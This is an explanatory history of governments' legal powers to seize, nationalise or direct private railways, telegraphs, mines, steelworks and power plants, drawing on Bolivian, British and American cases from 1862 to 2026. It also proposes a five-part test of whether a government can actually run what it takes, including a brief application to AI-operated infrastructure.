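# Government emergency powers to seize or direct privately operated infrastructure

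## What governments take when they seize or direct infrastructure

Many governments can legally take over private companies that run railways, telephone networks, mines, steelworks and power plants, or give those companies orders. They have used these powers in war, during strikes and when an important business was about to close. Sometimes the state becomes the owner. Sometimes it takes possession temporarily, or leaves the owner in place and tells it what to do. In each case officials acquire a legal right, but not necessarily the practical ability to have the asset run as they want.

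A government that takes ownership of a power station also needs people who can run it. On May 1, 2010, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, issued *Decreto Supremo N° 0493* (2010), which nationalized private shareholdings in three companies that generated electricity for the national grid and gave the shares to the state power company, ENDE. The decree itself was sufficient proof of ENDE's title, so the change of ownership required little else. To keep the electricity supply going, Morales also ordered ENDE's general manager to take control, promised him police support, and threatened to prosecute anyone who disrupted the supply. He guaranteed the job of every worker except senior managers and directors, presumably because ENDE could replace the people who answered to the old shareholders more easily than the people who ran the turbines. Police moved into the companies' offices, according to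 VOA's *Bolivia Nationalizes Power Companies*. ENDE's president, Roberto Peredo, said at one of the plants that the takeover had gone on all morning (Taipei Times, 2010).

### The types of power

Nationalization transfers ownership to the state. A government can take a company's shares, as Morales did. The company then survives with its contracts and staff, and only the shareholder changes. Alternatively, the government can take the assets and leave the corporate shell behind. In 2026 the UK Parliament passed legislation allowing ministers to do either with steelmakers.

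In a seizure, the government takes possession of a private asset or business, usually temporarily and without becoming its owner. President Woodrow Wilson (1917) took possession of the American railroads this way and told their boards, officers and employees to continue working in their companies' names. In a token seizure, the existing managers keep running the business in the government's name, so very little changes day to day.

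Requisition is the compulsory taking of property, or of its use, for a public purpose. Lawyers do not always distinguish it from seizure, but a government typically requisitions property it intends to use itself, such as a ship, a building or a stock of fuel, whereas it seizes an operating business.

A direction is a binding order to an owner or operator about what to do with an asset it keeps. Under the UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, a minister can direct a steelmaker to use its equipment in a specified way, sign contracts, appoint officers or pay particular people. The Act backs directions with a step-in power, which is legal authority for officials to operate or alter a private company's systems themselves. If the steelmaker disobeys a direction, or the minister sees a risk that it will, the minister may do anything the company could have done to keep the equipment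 in use, and the law treats the minister's actions as the company's own.

A priority order is narrower than any of these. It obliges a company to fill the government's order before its other contracts, but it does not give the government control of the factory. The best-known American authority for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950.

| Power | Who owns | Who commands | Who operates | Who bears losses |
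|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | The state | The state | Usually the existing workforce, often under new managers | The state, from the transfer onward |
| Seizure | The private owner | The state | Usually the existing managers and workforce | Usually the state while it holds the business |
| Requisition | The state, or the private owner if the state takes only the use | The state | The state or its contractors, sometimes with the owner's crew | The state pays for the property or its use |
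| Direction | The private owner | The state on the matters it specifies, the owner on the rest | The owner's workforce | The owner, unless the law or a minister provides money |
| Priority order | The private owner | The owner, except over the order of deliveries | The owner's workforce | The owner, who still receives payment for the goods |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Parliament passed the 2025 Act in response to the threatened closure of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe in northern England, which belonged to British Steel, a company owned by the Chinese group Jingye. Jingye kept all the shares, but its representatives could no longer enter the site or access the company's accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). Legally, the government was directing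 a company that Jingye still owned, but in practice this was close to a seizure.

It is also hard to say who bears the losses. Parliament made the government's costs of intervening a debt that British Steel or other companies in its group would owe to the Crown. By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million on the intervention, including £359 million in funding for the company, and the National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel would be able to repay it. The loss formally falls on the private side, but for now taxpayers are bearing it. ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported that the government moved from operational control to full ownership in July 2026, fifteen months after it began directing the steelworks.

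### Where the power comes from

Most emergency powers over infrastructure rest on a statute, which a legislature may have passed years before the government uses it or on the same day. In August 1916, Congress empowered the president to take possession of any transportation system "in time of war," a little over seven months before the United States entered World War I. Britain's Parliament passed the 2025 steel law in a single Saturday sitting. Some governments also invoke a constitution. Morales cited articles of Bolivia's constitution that give the state direction and control of strategic sectors, including energy.

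British ministers also have an older source of power, the royal prerogative. It consists of the Crown's remaining legal powers, which ministers can exercise without an Act of Parliament, and it covers the defense of the realm. The House of Lords, then the highest court, narrowed it in 1920 in a case about a London hotel that the government had requisitioned during the First World War to house military staff. The government argued that under the prerogative the owners had no right to compensation. The judges held that where a statute regulates the same matter, the Crown must act under the statute and accept its conditions, including payment.

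American presidents have no prerogative, but some have claimed inherent executive power, meaning authority that comes with the office itself or with command of the armed forces. In 1952 the Supreme Court rejected that claim as a basis for President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Presidents can also use the claim to back up a statute. In the press statement that accompanied the railroad takeover, President Wilson relied on the 1916 Act (Wilson, 1917, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*). In the formal proclamation he also invoked the declarations of war and "all other powers" that might enable him to act, as a precaution in case a court read the statute narrowly.

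### The usual limits

Not all of these powers require a declared emergency. The 1916 Act required a war, but Britain's 2025 Act requires only that a minister thinks steelmaking equipment is at risk of falling idle and considers its continued use to be in the public interest. Time limits also vary. Congress promised in 1918 to return the railroads to their owners within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The 2025 Act has no expiry date, and the National Audit Office found that the government had intervened at Scunthorpe without a clear exit strategy.

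Legislatures often approve takeovers in general terms beforehand, then examine the particular case afterwards. The UK's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on July 15, 2026. Ministers signed the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* the same day, and the regulations took effect on July 16. Hansard's *British Steel* (2026) records the Commons debate that followed, in which the minister Blair McDougall apologized that members had not seen the regulations before they took effect. He said the transfer had to happen outside working hours, partly for "operational continuity."

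Courts can restrain a government, as they did in 1952, but legislators can also let it use the courts against companies. Under the 2025 Act, the minister may ask the High Court for an injunction against a steelmaker or its directors. The Act also bars lawsuits against people for obeying a direction.

The US Constitution requires just compensation when government takes private property for public use. International law has a similar rule for foreign investors. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide from the United Nations trade and development body, lists four conditions for a lawful taking: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process of law, and compensation. These conditions can apply even when the owner keeps legal title. UNCTAD also counts as indirect expropriation some measures that deprive an owner of any meaningful ability to manage, use or control its property, but it excludes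 good-faith regulation that is proportionate and non-discriminatory. A government direction that is restrictive enough could therefore be treated as either indirect expropriation or legitimate regulation.

The compensation owed can range from a generous sum to nothing. Wilson offered the railroads a guaranteed annual sum close to their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917. McDougall told the Commons that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye was due, which "could be nil." Payment also tends to come late, so a duty to pay may deter a government from a takeover but does little to delay one. ENDE's officials were inside the Bolivian plants within hours, but Rurelec, the British company that had held just over half of one of the generators, did not agree its compensation until May 2014. It settled for $31.7 million, about $10 million less than an arbitration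 tribunal had set, according to MercoPress' *UK company reaches compensation agreement with Bolivian government* (2014).

### A test of effective control

All these limits concern whether a government may act and what it owes. They have no bearing on whether it can run what it has taken. "Owning a steel company is not the same as having steel capability," a Liberal Democrat member told the Commons on the day of the British Steel transfer. The member had in mind specialist grades of steel that no British mill makes, but the distinction applies more widely. Effective control is the ability to make an asset do what one decides, including stopping it and running it. It breaks down into five things that an official could check, preferably before signing anything:

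1. Legal authority. Does a valid law cover this asset, this order and the people who must carry it out?
2. Physical and login access. Can the government's people get into the site, the control room and the administrator accounts?
3. Skilled people. Will enough people who can do the work turn up and take the government's orders?
4. Working knowledge of the system. Does someone on the government's side know this particular installation, with its present condition, its settings, its suppliers and its faults?
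5. The ability to stop it and keep the service going without it. Can officials shut the asset down safely, and is there another way to supply what it supplied?

Legal authority is often the quickest thing for a government to obtain, and it can help the government get the other things it needs. The British steel law requires anyone on the premises, or anyone who has dealings with the company, to give the minister whatever help he reasonably requires or face up to two years in prison. Such a duty can bring a reluctant engineer to the control room, but it doesn't help if there is no engineer to call on.

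Governments that take control of infrastructure need both physical and electronic access. At Scunthorpe, the government had to keep the owner out of the accounts as well as off the premises, and it later paid for a cyber security review of the company. If a plant runs on software, officials in the control room cannot operate it without working credentials.

The need for skilled people is clearest when a government already controls a site by force. Russian troops had held the territory around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since March 2022, and that October Vladimir Putin signed a decree designating the plant federal property. DW's *Putin decrees takeover of Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* noted that Ukrainian technicians were still operating it. Ukraine rejected the Russian claim, but even undisputed ownership would not have provided the staff to run the plant. Russia pressed the operators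 to sign new contracts with its state nuclear company, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Claims to Federalize Ukrainian Nuclear Plant*.

Working knowledge of a particular plant is distinct from skill. An experienced furnace engineer from another works would understand blast furnaces but not know how much ore was in the yard at Scunthorpe or which repairs the company had put off. British officials depended on the company's managers for reports on its raw materials, and learned only on March 31, 2025 that orders were being canceled or diverted. Less than four weeks later, with the government in charge, the stock of iron ore pellets was one day away from its minimum level. Old equipment and years of limited maintenance also caused unplanned outages, which helped keep production below target in almost every week the National Audit Office examined.

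The ability to stop an asset matters even to a government that only wants to keep it running, because whoever cannot do without a service has to accept its providers' terms. An order to stop a blast furnace may be almost impossible to reverse, because restarting a furnace once it has cooled is costly and complicated. Scunthorpe's two blast furnaces were the last in Britain, and British Steel supplied 80 percent of the steel required by Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway track. A grid with spare generating capacity poses much less of a problem, because its operators can shut down one station and rely on the others.

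The relative importance of the five varies from place to place, and one can partly make up for another. A loyal workforce brings most of the working knowledge with it. Nearly every other gap is less dangerous when there is a good fallback operation, meaning a way to run the infrastructure by hand or with simpler equipment when its usual control system is unavailable.

When the US government took over the railroads in December 1917, its legal authority was about as complete as drafting could make it. Wilson declared that from noon on the 28th every system would "conclusively be deemed" in the government's possession, with no further act or notice. Officials could enter yards, stations and offices freely. For skill and working knowledge, the government relied on the dispatchers, engine crews and managers, whom Wilson had told to carry on. It could halt a train or shut out civilian freight by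 order, but it had no other means of moving the same tonnage across the continent.

The same checks give different results for an AI-operated system, meaning infrastructure whose routine operating decisions are left to AI, with or without human supervision. An order addressed to a utility may not bind the separate company that supplies the AI model, or the data center, possibly abroad, where the model runs. Access depends far more on credentials than on physical entry. Instructing employees to carry on as usual achieves little if none of them was making the routine decisions, and the people who once made them may have retired. Some of the knowledge needed to run the system is in a trained model that its developers only partly understand. Switching off the AI is also different from stopping the plant, and the operator can test beforehand whether a human crew could keep the plant running without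 the AI.

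## Railways, telegraphs and telephones under state control, 1862 to 1920

American presidents first received a general power to seize railroads and telegraph lines during the Civil War. In January 1862 Congress authorized Abraham Lincoln to take possession of any or all of them, including their rolling stock, offices and workshops, whenever he judged that public safety required it. He could also put the companies' officers and employees under military control, which made them subject to the articles of war. In districts where rebels had overwhelmed the ordinary courts, a court-martial could impose the death penalty on anyone who resisted the government's use of the lines. Three commissioners would assess how much the companies were owed and submit their awards to Congress.

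Lincoln made modest use of these powers. His order of February 25, 1862, *Taking into Military Possession all Telegraph Lines in the United States*, took possession of every telegraph line but disclaimed any intention of interfering with the companies' ordinary affairs or with private business. His main concern was military news. The order banned unauthorized telegrams about military operations, and any newspaper that printed unauthorized military news would lose the use of the telegraph and the right to send its copies by rail. Lincoln appointed two telegraph executives, Edward Sanford and Anson Stager, to supervise the lines.

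On May 25 he took military possession of the railroads as well. The order, which Civil War Notebook's *Seizure of Railroads* (2012) reprints from an Iowa newspaper, required the companies and their staff to stand ready to carry troops and munitions "to the exclusion of all other business." The North had nearly 25,000 miles of track, all of it privately owned, according to Civil War Months' *The U.S. Military Railroad* (2022). The owners continued to run nearly all of it, and in practice the order only required them to carry military traffic first. The army created its own organization, the U.S. Military Railroads, but used it mainly on captured lines in the South, where it could not rely on the owners to cooperate. In the North the threat of a real seizure was probably useful, because many railroad heads had been charging the government exorbitant fees for displacing civilian traffic.

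### Britain's committee of managers

Britain took control of its railways on August 4, 1914, the day it declared war on Germany. The Regulation of the Forces Act 1871 allowed a minister to take possession of railways in an emergency, but each warrant lasted only a week, so the government had to keep renewing them. Ministers gave their instructions through the Railway Executive Committee, a group of general managers from the main companies. A minister was its chairman in name, but Herbert Walker, who managed the London and South Western Railway, led it in practice. Each company's managers and staff kept their jobs and carried out the committee's instructions on their own lines.

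The government guaranteed the companies their net receipts of 1913, with minor adjustments. Shareholders therefore had little to gain by resisting, and managers could give military trains priority without harming their companies. The guarantee also established from the start that the companies would be paid, whereas the owners of a London hotel requisitioned during the same war had to litigate as far as the House of Lords for compensation.

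### Why Wilson took the railroads

The United States tried to avoid such a takeover. After it entered the war in April 1917, a committee of railroad executives attempted to coordinate the already strained network voluntarily. Freight for Europe converged on a few Atlantic ports, and when no ship was ready, the loaded cars stood in the yards. They could not go back inland for another load, so congestion on the coast caused a shortage of cars elsewhere. In *The Wires Go to War*, a history of the telephone takeover, Janson and Yoo (2013) judge that the traffic brought the railroads to the brink of collapse.

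The executives could ask a company to hand freight to a competitor with a clearer line, but that company lost the revenue and the committee had no power to compensate it. A single authority in control of the railroads could reroute the traffic and make up the losses. In a statement reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), Wilson praised the executives' zeal but said that several railroads had already lost earnings by following their instructions. He added that every other great power in the war had already taken control of this kind.

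Wilson signed his proclamation on December 26, 1917, under the 1916 Army appropriations statute, and took possession of the railroads two days later. He appointed William McAdoo, his son-in-law and secretary of the Treasury, as director general of railroads. Wilson wanted the same man in both jobs to keep railroad and government borrowing from conflicting, since both relied on the same investors. McAdoo took charge of 2,905 railway companies, 185 of which operated major systems.

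McAdoo left the existing staff in place, as Wilson had directed, but in his first general order he told them to run the network as one system. Companies had to share terminals, tracks and equipment. Freight would take the shortest route, even if the shipper had asked for another or the route used a competitor's line. McAdoo then filled the new Railroad Administration's regional and district posts with experienced railroad managers, according to Financial History (2024), and told them to put aside their loyalty to their own companies.

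### What the government promised to pay

Wilson had promised the owners compensation before he had the money to pay it. The newspaper report *President Outlines Views in Address* recorded that on January 4, 1918, he asked Congress for $500 million and a guarantee based on the companies' recent income. Congress agreed to both in the Federal Control Act, which became law on March 21, almost three months after the takeover.

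The U.S. Congress (1918) made the three-year average of operating income that Wilson had offered the maximum standard payment. Suppose that an imaginary railroad had operating income of $8 million in the first of the three years, $10 million in the second and $12 million in the third:

(8 + 10 + 12) ÷ 3 = $10 million a year

If the railroad earned $13 million in a year under federal control, the government kept the $3 million above the guaranteed $10 million. If it earned only $7 million, the government made up the $3 million shortfall. Over the 26 months of federal control, the company would receive about $21.7 million regardless of its earnings, and it would have to pay its own war taxes out of that.

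This railroad had been growing, so it would receive less than in its best year, but it no longer bore the risk of running trains in wartime. If it spent $5 million on extra track with the president's approval, and he set the return on such spending at 6 percent, its annual payment would rise by $300,000. A company whose income in the three years had been abnormally low could ask the president for a higher payment.

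Under the Act, a company that had not accepted an offer could still receive up to 90 percent of the estimated payment, or $9 million a year in this example, so it could wait for a ruling without running out of money. A board of three referees would consider its claim. If the board's report did not lead to a settlement, either side could go to the Court of Claims. Whichever side owed a balance had to pay 6 percent interest on it.

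When federal control ended, the government had to return each railroad in substantially as good repair and as completely equipped as when it took over. The $500 million went into a revolving fund for operating expenses, compensation and new equipment. The president could order a company to build track or buy locomotives and lend it the money from this fund at interest. This gave McAdoo control over investment as well as daily traffic.

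### What changed on the railroads

Officials used the power to invest on a large scale. *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads*, a short popular history, reports that they ordered more than 100,000 new railroad cars and 1,930 new steam locomotives, at a cost of $380 million. They also cut passenger services they considered inessential.

To avoid strikes, McAdoo ordered a series of wage increases, extended the eight-hour day to all railroad employees and encouraged collective bargaining, which helped the unions to recruit. He also set up an elaborate system of job classifications. To help pay for this, he raised all rates by 28 percent. He issued the new schedule on May 25, 1918, and it took effect in June.

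The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of railroad rates, could ordinarily suspend an increase while it investigated. The Federal Control Act removed that power for rates the president set. The commission could still hear complaints afterward, but it had to consider that the railroads were no longer competing.

### The telephone and telegraph takeover

The case for taking the nation's telephones and telegraphs was weaker. Wilson's railroad proclamation had already covered the telephone and telegraph lines that the railroads used in their operations. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) argues that neither the railroads' dependence on the telegraph nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking every telephone system in the country.

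Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted the government to own the telephone and telegraph systems since 1913. In June 1918 he told Congress that federal control would keep communications safe from spies and prevent the system from being paralyzed. Telegraph operators were threatening to strike because Western Union refused to accept a union. President Wilson assured Congress that he would use the power only if they struck, and the House passed the resolution granting it by 222 votes to 4. Wilson signed it on July 16. Six days later, with no strike under way, he proclaimed that he was taking control of every telephone and telegraph system at the end of the month.

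The Post Office had neither the experience nor the staff to run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered the companies to keep operating. Employees kept their duties and reported to the same officers. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives, including two from AT&T, which controlled the largest group of telephone companies. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, had gone to his first meeting with Burleson feeling helpless, but soon became his confidential adviser.

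Burleson and Vail agreed about the industry's future. Vail had long argued for a single national telephone system, but in 1913 antitrust officials had obtained a promise from AT&T to stop buying its direct competitors. Burleson now ordered rival companies to press ahead with mergers and approved 34 consolidations of competing telephone businesses. He also gave AT&T generous terms, under which the government maintained the company's dividend of $8 a share, paid its taxes and took on the risks of operating the system.

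Within a month of the takeover, Burleson introduced installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had wanted for years, and justified them by the wartime need to save labor and materials. After the armistice he cut the charge to $3.50 but made it permanent. He also raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and approved higher local rates. Janson and Yoo put the total value of these increases at about $50 million.

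### The states' challenge over rates

State commissions normally decided what companies could charge for journeys and telephone calls within their borders, and many denied that the takeovers had changed this. State regulators won injunctions in ten states against $16 million of the telephone increases, and North Dakota's courts ordered McAdoo's successor to charge the old state rates on the railroads. On June 2, 1919, the Supreme Court ruled against the states on both telephone and railroad rates.

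In *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal government's power to set railroad rates, including local ones, under the Federal Control Act. The Act allowed the president to "initiate" rates, which North Dakota argued meant only proposing them. The state also argued that a clause preserving the states' "lawful police regulations" covered the regulation of local rates. Chief Justice Edward White replied that Congress had given the federal government complete possession and control of the railroads for a single purpose. He reasoned that a government running the railroads had to be able to set their charges, and that the Act expressly gave it that power. He rejected the presumption that state authority continued as before, because the Act's whole purpose was to replace the existing arrangement.

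The telephone case was harder, because the 1918 resolution did not mention rates. It too preserved the states' police regulations, except where they affected government messages or the companies' stocks and bonds. South Dakota argued that "police regulations" must cover state economic regulation in general, because otherwise Congress would not have needed an exception for stocks and bonds. White answered in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* that this turned a restriction on the states into a broad grant of power to them. A state could regulate a private company's rates because the company had a duty to charge reasonable ones, but once the federal government was providing the service, the state would be regulating the United States itself.

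South Dakota also argued that nothing in July 1918 had justified the takeover and that the government had acted from improper motives. The court declined to consider either point, reasoning that if Congress had given the president the power, judges could not review a claim that he had abused his discretion. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had agreed with the result in the railroad case, dissented without giving reasons. The ruling prevented states from undoing a takeover on the grounds that there was no emergency, though it did not establish that taking over the wires had been necessary.

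### Why both networks lost money

Federal control of the railroads ended with what Janson and Yoo call a substantial deficit, which they attribute to the cost of McAdoo's labor policies. His defenders could reply that prices and wages were rising throughout the economy, and that private managers would have faced much the same costs. The delay in raising rates also contributed, because the government owed the companies their guaranteed income from the start of 1918 but collected the old rates until June.

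Part of the deficit came from the government's payment guarantee. In the worked example, the railroad that earned $7 million made an operating profit, but the government still lost $3 million on it. Under private control, shareholders would have received a smaller profit or shippers would have paid more. The guarantee moved that risk to taxpayers, so the government could lose money even if the railroads were well run.

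The telephone accounts give some support to the view that wartime costs were mainly responsible for the losses. Burleson was hard on the unions, whereas McAdoo had been generous, yet the wires lost money too. The losses cost the Treasury about $13 million, after AT&T had forgiven $4 million of what it was owed. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, told Congress that the government had lost money because rates had not risen as quickly as expenses. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and copper had doubled in price between 1914 and 1917, before the government took over. Kingsbury was also arguing for higher rates after the return to private control, so he had an interest in blaming costs. He conceded that federal control had put some extra pressure on wages.

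Comparing the two cases makes it unlikely that generosity to workers was the only reason government operation lost money, but it does not show how much McAdoo's wage increases added to the railroad deficit.

The public had expected government control to make telephone service cheaper, and the rate increases turned many people against it. By the summer of 1919, AT&T, the independent companies, the state regulators and the unions all wanted the wires returned to private control. Congress gave them back at midnight on July 31, 1919, one year after the takeover.

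The railroads took longer to return to private operation. Their owners were in no hurry because McAdoo's administration had been more generous over rates than the Interstate Commerce Commission, and the unions were happy with their new wages and working rules. The shippers, who had paid for much of this, wanted the old system back. Wilson announced that he would return the lines on March 1, 1920, which put pressure on Congress to agree on terms. The *Transportation Act of 1920* restored private operation but not full competition. It allowed companies to pool traffic with the commission's approval and gave the commission power to set minimum as well as maximum rates.

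Martorelli (2024) calls the railroad experiment reasonably successful but controversial. Winding it up took far longer than starting it. *Proclamation, December 14, 1925* (Coolidge, 1925) appointed a new director general of railroads nearly six years after the railroads were returned to their owners.

### Control through the existing managers

The telegraph and telephone systems resembled the railroads on the five-part test of effective control. The law was clear, and nearly everything else depended on the companies' own staff, who now worked for the government. The companies relied on this arrangement in the rate cases. Northern Pacific told the courts that the director general's agents, rather than company officials, had collected the disputed charges. The telephone companies said their staff were taking part only as employees of the United States.

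McAdoo's managers sent freight over competitors' lines and opened their terminals to rivals, which the owners had good commercial reasons not to do themselves. Without changes like these, both takeovers would have been token seizures. The income guarantee made it much easier for the managers to comply, because a company no longer lost money when a competitor carried its freight.

The telephone takeover is weaker evidence because AT&T already wanted the mergers Burleson ordered and most of his price increases, which makes its managers' obedience hard to distinguish from agreement. The case of Clarence Mackay, who ran the Commercial Cable Company, is more informative. Burleson wanted the company's Atlantic telegraph cables and Western Union's to operate as one system, and in December 1918 Mackay refused. Burleson transferred management of the cables to the president of Western Union. When the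 company kept resisting, he removed its officers and directors in March 1919 and put a member of his operating board in charge. He could overrule Mackay because other people who knew the industry were willing to do the job, and the Post Office would have had no replacements if all the executives had refused together.

Burleson had no similar reserve of telephone operators, and the exchanges could not run without them. In April 1919 a large strike spread across parts of New England. The government had taken over the employers' side of the dispute when it took over their lines. Burleson declared that government employees could not strike, but this did not bring anyone back to work. He told Wilson that meeting the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the Bell companies, which AT&T controlled, nearly $40 million a year and the independents nearly $12 million.

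Radio was the exception because the Navy already had trained operators of its own. On April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war, Wilson used a 1912 statute to take control of the country's radio stations. The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its network and shut all the others. It also made amateurs lower their antennas and seal their equipment. The Navy could do without most of the stations it closed. McAdoo and Burleson could have given similar orders to a railroad or a telephone exchange, but they needed those services to keep running.

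## Seizures of struck plants, mines and railroads, 1941 to 1951

American presidents have seized private businesses in about 70 labor disputes, most of them during World War II. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, put the wartime number at more than four dozen. Woodrow Wilson had taken the railroads in 1917 to change how they were run, but Franklin Roosevelt usually seized a factory because its workers had stopped work or its owner had rejected a government ruling in a labor dispute.

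Strikes became an urgent problem before the United States entered the war. Those affecting defense production rose from 20 in the last quarter of 1940 to 57 in the first quarter of 1941, according to the Army's official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower*. They took up only about 1 percent of working time, but a small strike could delay work at many factories. In March 1941 about 400 men walked out of a Los Angeles firm that made castings for practically every aircraft manufacturer on the West Coast.

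The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, which introduced a peacetime draft, also allowed the president to take over a plant whose owner refused a compulsory defense order. It did not mention strikes. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, union and business leaders pledged to avoid strikes and lockouts and to let a new National War Labor Board settle their disputes. The board's decisions were not legally binding, so the government began to enforce them by seizing the businesses of those who disobeyed.

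Congress gave seizures a clear legal basis in the War Labor Disputes Act, which it passed over Roosevelt's veto on June 25, 1943. The president could seize any plant, mine or facility useful to the war effort if he found that a labor dispute was interrupting its work and would unduly impede the war. Anyone who encouraged, directed or funded a strike at a seized facility risked a fine of $5,000, a year in prison, or both, but workers committed no offense by just stopping work. The government had to keep existing wages and conditions unless the War Labor Board approved a change.

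Officials gradually began seizing plants for reasons less connected to war production. In August 1942 the Army took over the S. A. Woods Company of Boston, whose shell plant was in full production, because the owners had rejected a War Labor Board order. In November 1943 it took over struck tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that processed leather for pocketbooks. A War Department labor official wrote in an internal memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such." He explained that it cared about the rule that nobody should strike while a dispute awaited settlement.

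### How a token seizure worked

The coal seizure of 1943 shows that a token seizure did not have to disrupt much. On May 1 Roosevelt ordered the secretary of the interior to take possession of any coal mine where a strike had begun or was threatened. The secretary's order that day covered most of the nation's mines. As the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government required mine officials to agree to act as its agents. Every mine had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property," and officials appealed to the miners to dig coal as a public duty.

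When President Truman seized the soft-coal mines in 1946, his Coal Mines Administrator issued regulations that made the companies' managers operating managers for the government. They kept substantially the same functions as before, though the administrator could remove them. The regulations also kept the mines' earnings and liabilities off the government's accounts. The companies still owed their taxes, and people could still sue them.

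The Army had similar routines for the factories it seized, and in most cases it appointed the company as its agent. Later in the war it relied largely on administrative methods and did not need large numbers of combat troops, according to *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders 1877-1945* (Laurie and Cole, 1997). Before leaving, its labor officer was supposed to clear up outstanding grievances, hand over union dues and urge both sides to sign a contract. Army planners suggested withdrawing at the end of a shift if the government was funding operations, and during a shift if the company was.

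Some seizures were short. When Roosevelt (1944) took over a group of plants in the Toledo area that November, he ordered that they be returned within 60 days of regaining their earlier efficiency. The Army held the Cleveland Graphite Bronze Company, which made bearings, from September 6 to November 11, 1944, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. The government seized the railroads in December 1943, May 1946 and August 1950, but left their managers to run them. Truman made the 1950 seizure under the same 1916 statute that Wilson had used.

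### Troops at North American Aviation

North American Aviation was producing about a fifth of the country's military planes when workers at its plant in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, went on strike in June 1941. Some 2,000 pickets stopped 1,000 men from returning to work and threw tear gas bombs back at the police, according to the newspaper report *Strike Broken*. In *Executive Order 8773*, issued on June 9, Roosevelt (1941) told the secretary of war to take possession of the plant, operate it and protect workers who returned. He cited the Constitution, the laws and his position as commander in chief, but no particular statute.

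The New Zealand newspaper Press (1941) reported that some pickets held up placards welcoming the Army and asking it to keep out strikebreakers. The soldiers instead cleared a way to the gates and bayoneted a striker who refused to move. Roosevelt warned that men with draft deferments would lose them if they left their jobs.

Seizing the plant did not immediately bring its workers back. Only 900 men reported for a night shift that normally had 6,000, although 3,500 troops were at the plant, according to another newspaper report, *More Like Revolt*. Workers returned after their leaders told a rally that "you can't beat the Army," according to a photograph caption at Calisphere (1941). The Army then suspended seven workers, including two members of the union's bargaining committee, according to a second caption at Calisphere (1941).

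According to the popular account *FDR forced to send in military during 1941 North American Aviation strike*, production was back to normal by June 12, and a contract approved on July 1 gave the workers the raises they had demanded. If that is right, the Army broke the strike but the workers still won their pay demands.

The strikers were also isolated. Their own union, the United Auto Workers, and its parent federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, both supported the military's intervention, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2025). At least 1,000 men had wanted to return to work before the soldiers arrived. Inglewood is therefore weak evidence that troops could have ended a strike backed by a united union.

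### Owners who refused to cooperate

A token seizure depended on the company's managers, so an uncooperative owner posed a problem. The managers of Air Associates, a maker of aircraft parts, had repeatedly defied the federal labor boards. The Army took possession on October 31, 1941, and production soon returned to normal. The War Department then pressed the company's directors to replace the managers, and they reluctantly did. The new president signed a union contract in December, and the Army left three days later. Within three months the company had fallen behind on production again, and it improved only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* does not explain the recovery, but the old managers may have known the business better.

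The president and vice president of S. A. Woods held a controlling interest, so the Army had no independent board of directors to persuade. The Army brought in the Murray Company, a Texas manufacturer of cotton-processing machinery, to run the plants for the rest of the war. Murray agreed to the union terms that the owners had refused.

This gave the Army a willing operator, but one that made its own demands. Eventually the Army could buy all the shells it needed elsewhere for less. But the country had run short of the woodworking machinery that another Woods plant made, and Murray was reluctant to keep making it without the more profitable shell orders. The War Department also feared that closing the plants would damage the government's labor policy. For both reasons, it kept ordering shells from Woods until after Germany surrendered.

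Montgomery Ward, a retailer and mail-order company with 600 stores and 78,000 employees, was much harder to replace. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions. Early in 1944 he rejected a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract at the company's Chicago operations. The union struck on April 12, and on April 25 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to seize the Chicago properties.

Avery refused to leave his office, so Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered soldiers to remove him. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of two soldiers carrying him out of the building. In a Gallup poll, about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. The seizure also achieved little, because Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government left in less than two weeks, after the employees voted to keep their union, but Avery still would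 not extend the contract.

When workers at the company's Detroit stores struck that December, Roosevelt gave the job to the Army, over the War Department's objections. This time the general in charge, Joseph Byron, left Avery at his desk and took the office next door. According to Time's *The Army's Here Again*, the general and his staff used a pay telephone down the hall for a day, until they had their own switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so the officers searched for the records themselves.

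The Army also had to dismiss store managers and senior supervisors, and to take over other Montgomery Ward establishments that the seized ones depended on. It was now running a large part of the business against the owner's wishes. But it moved slowly, because a federal district court ruled the seizure illegal and ordered both sides to preserve the status quo during the appeal.

In June 1945 an appeals court held that a retailer was engaged in "production" under the 1943 Act, because the word covered handling and transporting goods. Most of the union's demands were in force by the time the Army left in October. The Supreme Court then had the case dismissed as moot, so the ruling set no precedent.

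### The coal miners and the courts

The government could replace an owner or a manager, but it could not replace several hundred thousand coal miners. It got them back to work after seizing the mines on May 1, 1943, but they struck again in June, while the government officially held the mines. The June strike helped persuade Congress to pass the War Labor Disputes Act.

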